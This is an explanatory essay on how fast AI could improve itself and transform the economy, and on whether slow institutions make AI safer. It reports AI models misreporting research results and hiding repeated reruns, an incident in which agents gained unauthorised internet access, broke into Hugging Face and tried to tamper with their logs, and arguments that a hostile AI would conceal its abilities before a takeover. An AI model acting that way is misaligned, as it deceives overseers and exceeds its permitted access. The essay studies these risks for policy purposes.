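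Ord emphasises how long each trip round the loop takes. However large the gain from each trip, efficiency can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The largest training runs can take three months or more. A laboratory that had to train a new model from scratch for every improvement could match the ten-day doublings in the table only if each run produced several doublings' worth of progress. Laboratories could instead keep improving an existing model with shorter bursts of training, although it is unclear how far that can go. Even with a three-month cycle, progress could be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

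All of these limits are technical or physical. Institutions matter again if a company needs more chips, because the data centres that house them need permits and power lines. An explosion in software progress alone would avoid that problem by getting more out of existing computers.

### Has the loop started?

The best evidence comes from METR, the evaluator that also measures time horizons. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

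The estimated speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, rests on an index that combines many test scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's tentative guess is that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

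In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If only software progress has sped up, it must be about two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as fast. Since the easiest ideas are also running out sooner, Cotra settles on roughly ten times.

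Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure. Such self-reports can be wrong, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. If Cotra is right that researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress, AI research has bottlenecks of its own.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't explain it, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the computers that run experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

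labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

If AI makes labour ten times as productive and experimental computing power stays the same, software progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If experimental computing power also grows 3.5-fold, the same speedup needs only a 3.5-fold rise in labour. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computers to test them, and when Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

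Google DeepMind found much less. The contents page of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research as the first finding, and automation of some components with people still involved as the second. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless much has changed since October or AI's help can be a major factor without speeding up research overall.

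*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do research alone. Epoch asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one.

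Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or barely mentioned this. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Epoch AI used only one technique for comparison, so a different technique might have produced quite different scores.

METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible. A model that can't invent a good technique can still write the code for a researcher who has one, and coding may take up most of a researcher's week. As long as people supply the ideas and check the results, they limit the pace, and the loop in Ord's equation is not yet closed. The results from Anthropic and Google are harder to reconcile. The companies may differ in how well they use AI, or Anthropic's index may exaggerate its acceleration. The lower figure of 1.4 for all companies gives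 some reason to suspect the index.

### Can governments get inside the laboratory?

Few laws slow AI research now, but legislators could change that. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before members of the US Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

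| Proposal | What it would add | Effect on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on how the regulator uses its power to block models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Small, if the company can use the model internally while it waits |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow | Potentially large |

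A rule that applies only at release mainly slows the impact takeoff, because the company's own researchers can use the system while customers wait. A limit on the growth of capabilities would slow the capability takeoff directly, and it resembles the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice its earlier rate, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it once made in three years. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their powers in advance and use them only if evidence of an explosion appears. They suggest placing inspectors inside AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at reactors, and finding ways to pause particular research work in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly written law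 to slow every company except a favoured one.

Inspectors would need considerable skill as well as access. Even METR's specialists and Anthropic's own researchers remained unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. Judging whether a company has crossed a threshold is also hard. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

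### Why a six-week delay might cost only three days

A company can also slow itself down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

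The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of waiting.

Such a small effect is plausible because the delay lets Anthropic's smaller-scale research continue. The January run can use six more weeks of ideas and may produce a better model than a November run would have. Chips that would have been used for pretraining can also run experiments in the meantime, which helps most if experiments are the bottleneck.

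Competitors also keep working while one company is delayed. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some dangerous capability on 1 June and a rival on 3 June. If Anthropic is delayed by six weeks, the world gets the capability only two days later.

The 14-day wait probably has a small effect for a related reason. If research is 20% faster with a new model than with the old one, a company that keeps using the old one for two weeks loses 2.8 days of progress. It would lose the full two weeks only if its research stopped.

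A delay would therefore matter more if every leading company had to observe it and it covered experiments as well as the main training run. Tadepalli argues that his findings favour rules restricting computing power for research, which would cover experiments. Competing companies are unlikely to accept such limits voluntarily, so a longer delay would probably need a law or an agreement between governments.

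### From software to factories

AI that designs better AI still has to build things before it can change the physical economy much. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how automated factories could eventually build more automated factories. They expect this process to start after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but would need years to make millions of robots.

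| Stage | Estimated speed | Where institutions could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | A one-off rise of about tenfold in physical output | Privacy and labour law, union contracts, trade licences |
| Robot factories build robot factories | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first | Land, building and pollution permits, power lines |
| Nanotechnology: tiny machines build objects from very small parts | Doublings in days or weeks | Any future controls on machines that copy themselves |

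The tenfold figure for the first stage comes from multiplying three rough guesses. Workers would become twice as productive with constant advice from AI, organisations would be run three times as well, and twice as many people would do manual work because AI had taken over office jobs.

Each guess depends on consent. The advice requires workers to wear cameras and microphones so that AI can watch what they do. In Germany, if a company has a works council, which represents the staff, the employer needs the council's agreement to install equipment that can monitor them. Former office workers would need licences for some trades, such as electrical work in many places. Davidson and Hadshar mention regulation in a single clause, as one of the human factors that affect the speed of this stage.

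In the second stage, robots would do all the physical work, including making more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that abundant AI labour could cut this to about a year with current physical technology. Production would then become cheaper with experience, as it has in other industries. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock.

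If the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and that time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. After just under six years, the number of robots would be doubling every week. Davidson and Hadshar argue that such speeds are physically possible because fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days. But flies, unlike robots, don't need steelworks to reproduce, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that flies may be too simple to be a good guide.

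Permits fit into Ord's argument about the time per cycle. Suppose each doubling requires new factory sites, and each round of sites takes two years to approve. The first doubling then takes three years instead of one. Later, when robots can build a factory in a week, a doubling still takes two years. A stock that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year, far faster than any large economy has grown. A fixed wait would therefore prevent weekly doublings but still allow growth far above normal. Growth would slow much more if agencies could approve only a fixed number of sites a year.

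Governments could also approve enough land for many doublings at once, so that permitting caused only one delay, at the start. But land would still become scarce eventually. Unless the factories became more compact, a self-sustaining group of them that covered one square kilometre would cover about 1,000 square kilometres after ten doublings and about a million after twenty, which is roughly one and a half times the area of Texas. People already own or live on most of the suitable land.

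Countries would probably differ in how quickly they gave permission. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage, which could let a country win the industrial race even if it lost the race to build advanced AI. China's power lines are evidence for such an advantage, and China also installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But an authoritarian government might hesitate to automate millions of people's jobs if it feared unrest.

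### *AI 2027* and its opposite

The best-known scenario in which both loops run quickly is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the story, an American company automates programming in early 2027 and then AI research. By autumn it is making about a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, and it has superintelligent AI around the end of the year.

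In the scenario, institutions hardly slow the company down because the American government fears losing to China. Both governments later set up special economic zones where robot factories can expand without the usual permits. The scenario assumes that rivalry removes political barriers and that AI can learn most of what it needs inside a data centre.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both assumptions because they think AI has to learn many jobs slowly, through use in real organisations. They also expect people to keep control of important decisions, partly because laws will require it and customers will demand it.

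Evidence from 2026 supports each side on different questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that METR's estimate puts AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) But the slow uptake in firms and the votes against data centres look much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Those observations only cover the impact of present AI, and the boldest claims in *AI 2027* are about systems nobody has built yet.

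In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches what they call strong AGI, roughly AI that can do all the mental work people do. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree, mainly about whether such AI is near and how quickly it would spread.

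Both sides also agree that companies should be more open about their systems, that governments should get better at tracking the industry, and that AI should be kept away from control of critical systems. Both think that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Economic statistics would be little help in detecting it, because a company could automate most of its research without visibly changing the rest of the economy.

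## Do slow institutions make AI safer or more dangerous?

If an AI company can automate most of its research while the rest of the economy looks normal, people outside may not notice that anything dangerous is happening. Two researchers debated this problem in 2021. They had in mind a scenario in which an AI system with goals its developers never intended takes control from people. Slow institutions also affect what criminals can do with AI, how much influence ordinary people keep, and who ends up with power.

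### Would the economy give any warning?

Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, predicted in a 2018 essay that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling it in one takes 100%. If Christiano is right, everyone will live through several years of growth far faster than today's before AI becomes powerful enough to take over.

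Christiano expected a slow takeoff because anyone who could build an extremely powerful system could have built a slightly weaker one a little earlier, and it would already have been worth a fortune. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that this would help with safety because governments would see the change coming, and researchers could study systems slightly less capable than people before they had to control more capable ones. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

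Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he expects world output to stay on trend until the world suddenly ends (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. Countries could also grow much richer by opening their borders and building more houses, but their laws forbid it, and he expects laws to forbid AIs from building houses too. In his view, only an AI powerful enough to get past the bureaucracy could transform the economy quickly, and an AI that powerful could also take over.

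He also argued that a hostile AI would hide what it can do. If its abilities doubled every six months and had to quadruple before it could win, its best plan would be to seem harmless for a year. It would therefore hold back its contribution to growth just when people most needed a warning.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had made a more general argument against watching economic output for warning signs. He argued that safety depends on the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the danger. Faster growth and the point of no return each follow some advance in AI after a delay, and the two delays need not be equal. Suppose AI that could speed up growth exists in 2030, and AI that could take over appears in 2033 and does so by 2034. If new technology takes two years to spread, growth rises in 2032, two years before the takeover. If it takes eight,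 growth would not rise until 2038, four years after the takeover. In this example, institutions that slow the spread of technology delay the warning but not the takeover.

Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not clearly speed up until the Industrial Revolution. Power can therefore shift without a boom in economic growth, though that shift took two centuries and AI might follow a different course. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could also come first.

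Christiano conceded that barriers could cause a sudden jump. He thinks a jump is very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people can't or won't use it to speed up AI research and then one day start. If a government banned the use of AI in research for five years and then lifted the ban, laboratories could apply five years of improvements at once. A limit that loosens in steps, like the adjustable cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, would avoid this.

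Events since 2021 partly support both men. Christiano predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming long before any catastrophe. That has happened, and so has much of the enormous investment he expected. Yudkowsky predicted that output would hardly respond, and American productivity growth of 2.1% looks ordinary. But regulation doesn't seem to be the main reason, since unreliable models and slow reorganisation explain more of the delay in offices. Their main disagreement is unresolved, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years.

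### What to watch instead

Christiano suggested in the same exchange that AI would reach a milestone when it made the whole field of AI research twice as productive. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled comes closest so far, though it covers only one company and AI may not have caused all of the increase. The estimate appeared while national statistics still looked normal, which suggests that measures of research give earlier warning than measures of output.

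Chan and colleagues want governments to collect several such measures, including the share of research contributions that AI makes and how quickly algorithms become more efficient, as well as reports of incidents inside the companies. In one incident they describe, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Such behaviour is a much more direct sign of danger than a rise in GDP.

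The companies own most of these data, so governments may need a new law to get them. Slow legislators would then delay the replacement warning too.

One way slow institutions make an AI takeover harder is by prolonging AI's dependence on human workers. An AI that seized control today would still need people to run power stations and replace broken chips, and permits, licences and union contracts delay the robots that could do this instead. The protection is only partial, because an AI could pay, deceive or threaten people to get the work done.

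### Attackers don't wait for approval

A gang can use AI to hack a hospital without the licence, procurement contract and union agreement that the hospital may need to defend itself. The table follows a hypothetical software flaw from the day it becomes public, assuming that AI makes technical work ten times faster for both attackers and defenders.

| | Without AI | With AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|
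| Gang writes a working attack | 30 days | 3 days |
| Hospital tests the fix | 5 days | Half a day |
| Hospital waits for the equipment maker's approval and a night when it can shut machines down | 40 days | 40 days |
| Time for which the hospital is exposed | 15 days | 37.5 days |

The hospital has the same AI as the gang but is exposed for more than twice as long. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar argument in September 2026, as reported by Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He quoted a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

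Technical progress has been very fast. In early 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which no earlier model had done. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

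The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The network also had nobody defending it. A security team that noticed the intruder could have cut it off within minutes, without asking a committee. The result therefore applies less to a bank with overnight security staff than to a school or a small council, where nobody may look at the logs until Monday.

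Safeguards also help only while attackers depend on the company that made the model, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open models lagged the best closed ones in cybersecurity by 6 to 10 months. The lag was shorter in later tests, though the institute warned that open models might not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly. If the lag is six months, defenders would have until about mid-2027, and many public bodies take more than six months to buy new software.

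Attacks rose later than many officials had feared. In September observers had seen no increase to match AI's new abilities, but by late November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models, among other tools, and exploited only old weaknesses that defenders could have fixed years ago.

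Software makers have used AI to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. This helps organisations that install fixes quickly, but it may put others at greater risk, since a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

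In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman speed for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

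### Replacing the world's encryption

Changing the world's encryption takes far longer than fixing one program. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, though nobody is known to have built one. The American standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016, published the first standards in 2024, and proposed to phase out the old methods by 2035. Banks, governments and equipment makers have to find every use of the old methods, agree on new ones with everyone they exchange data with, and sometimes replace chips.

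Delay in switching encryption methods matters even before an attack is possible, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose messages need to stay secret for ten years, a working attack is twelve years away, and the switch takes nine. Anything sent with the old methods more than two years from now will become readable before its ten years are up, so seven years of messages are at risk. If the switch took only two years, none would be. AI could help someone find a better attack. If that brought the attack forward to eight years from now, messages from the past two years would already be at risk, and even an immediate switch couldn't protect them.

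Few people oppose the new standards, so this delay is more organisational than political. It still favours attackers, who need only one working method, while defenders have to change millions of systems.

### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Attackers also face obstacles when they have to work with physical things. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Both groups tried five tasks that together resembled producing a virus in a laboratory. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

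Those percentages represent about four and five people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that instructions alone did not turn a beginner into a competent biologist. But because it tested beginners using models from mid-2025, it provides little evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the models of late 2026.

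Institutions can also make a biological attack harder. Someone who wants to make a virus may have to order synthetic DNA, and the supplier can check the order against a list of dangerous sequences. Rules requiring such checks work because the attacker needs help from a law-abiding company, whereas a hacker with a downloaded model doesn't need that help.

If prevention fails, slow institutions become dangerous again. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. If infections double every week, a response that starts four weeks late faces sixteen times as many infections.

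### When a signature becomes a formality

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could also lose control without any attack or hostile AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, leaders have less reason to consider what people want. These losses of influence can reinforce one another, because a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits lobbying for laws that suit it.

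Laws that require human approval slow this handover. For example, a physician must interpret every American mammogram, so radiologists still have a say in how hospitals use AI. No such rule covers AI research, so companies can hand work over as fast as their models allow.

But a legal requirement for human sign-off can stay in place after people have stopped making the decisions. A benefits officer with eight hours a day can spend 12 minutes on each of 40 claims. If AI prepares 400 files a day, the officer has 72 seconds for each, and at 4,000 files, about 7 seconds. The officer still signs every decision, as the law requires, but in practice the AI has made it. Legislators could limit the number of cases per officer, but this would give up most of the savings.

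Competition makes such limits hard to keep. A bank that spends 12 minutes on a loan application will lose customers to one that spends seven seconds, unless the same rule binds both. Its managers might prefer to have people make the decisions but still feel they had to hand them to AI.

Slow institutions help more clearly here than against hackers, because this harm comes from widespread use of AI. They give voters time to demand a share of the gains or the right to appeal decisions to a person, while governments still depend on voters. However, Kulveit and colleagues' theory is hard to test, because the early stages of the process it describes would look like ordinary automation, which has usually made people richer.

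### Who can ignore the rules?

Suppose a legislature has 50 staff overseeing a security agency of 5,000, so each overseer has to keep track of 100 people. The agency adopts AI that makes each employee as productive as ten, while the legislature waits three years for its own procurement and privacy reviews. Each overseer then has to keep track of the equivalent of 1,000 people, although the agency's legal powers haven't changed. If both had adopted AI at once, the ratio would have stayed the same.

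Slow institutions can concentrate power because they hold back those who follow the rules, which strengthens those who are exempt, can afford the penalties or can get the rules changed. Security agencies are often exempt from rules that bind other public bodies. In Southaven, xAI ran its turbines for more than a year while the courts considered whether it needed a permit.

Chan and colleagues note that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. They also warn that automating the work of the state would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power, but their attempt collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces that followed every order would not have refused to attack.

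Fast-moving events favour leaders who can act alone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century's technology arriving in a decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within a day would probably have been quite different and far riskier. A 31-hour crisis leaves hardly any time to recall a legislature, so a president or a company's chief executive would probably make the decisions.

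Slow procedures can also protect people from a ruler. The many veto points that Fukuyama blames for unbuilt infrastructure also make it hard for a president to cancel an election or pack the courts by legal means. This protection lasts only while officials and soldiers obey the law and the institutions can understand what the executive is doing. Courts and legislatures therefore have good reason to adopt AI early, even if they keep their procedures slow.

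### Does slow diffusion buy time?

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society can use slow diffusion to build resilience, its capacity to withstand harm and recover. They prefer this to nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI. Inspectors can track the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, but AI has no comparable ingredient. One breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat the controls, leaving a society that had relied on them with no other defence.

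Resilience relies on many defences against attacks that use AI. A model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen spam filters, browsers and staff training. These defences also work against human fraudsters, so the money isn't wasted if AI turns out to be less dangerous than feared.

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also protects against misaligned AI. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, the owner will switch it off long before anyone puts a similar system in charge of a factory. People can learn from a series of small failures before a large one happens. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question.

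This argument is convincing for systems that can't do harm until an institution approves their use, such as a diagnostic tool or an automated benefits office. Slow institutions give much less protection when the harm doesn't require deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them for such work. Trials in unimportant jobs would also fail to expose a system that behaved well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception, but they describe this as an engineering problem that still needs work.

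The time that slow diffusion provides is useful only if governments act. Congress has to fund resilience measures, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and water companies have to take part. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that veto points and excessive procedure have weakened the American government's ability to do this. They also say the federal government has not yet taken concrete action even on measures that they and their opponents both support, such as transparency requirements and audits. The institutions that slow AI's spread through the economy therefore also slow preparations for its dangers.

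### Which barriers could come down?

A reform that speeds up good uses of AI often speeds up harmful ones. Faster permits for power lines would lower electricity bills but also let AI companies train larger models sooner. Open-weight models help small firms and defenders, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and recommend starting with measures that would help however AI turns out, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

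Different barriers slow down different groups, so governments could lower some and keep others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for a similar idea, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

| Barrier | Whom it mainly slows | What lowering it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals before a hospital can install a security fix | Defenders | Shorten the time hospitals are exposed, with some risk that a bad fix stops a machine |
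| Government rules on buying AI | Courts, regulators and legislators' staff, more than security agencies | Help overseers keep up, if they get access as early as the agencies they oversee |
| Contract delays before drug trials | Drug developers | Bring treatments sooner, with little benefit to attackers |
| Permits for power lines and data centres | Everyone who needs new power, including AI developers | Make power cheaper and speed up AI development |
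| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Attackers, and researchers slightly | Make attacks easier |
| Human approval of important decisions | Organisations that want to replace staff | Cut costs and speed up the loss of human influence |

The case for lowering a barrier is strongest when attackers never face it. For example, making hospitals wait for an equipment maker's permission doesn't protect them from gangs, which attack without asking for it. Attackers do face DNA checks, which governments could make stricter.

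Slow permitting for power projects is the hardest case because it delays both the benefits and the hazards of AI. A government could give priority to power lines for homes and factories, or offer AI developers faster permits in return for inspections and reports on their research. Both policies would be difficult to enforce, because electricity from a new line can serve any customer and developers can build abroad.

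Selective reform also has a political weakness, because everyone will claim that their own project is protective and the best-connected are the most likely to win an exemption. The Pentagon made such a claim for one company when it told a court that it needed Grok. A legislature could guard against this by giving its own auditors access to AI before it exempts anyone else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove needless obstacles to their own use of AI now, because an intelligence explosion might not leave enough time to write new procedures. Speeding up security fixes for hospitals is another reform that could start now, since criminals are already using current AI models to exploit old flaws.
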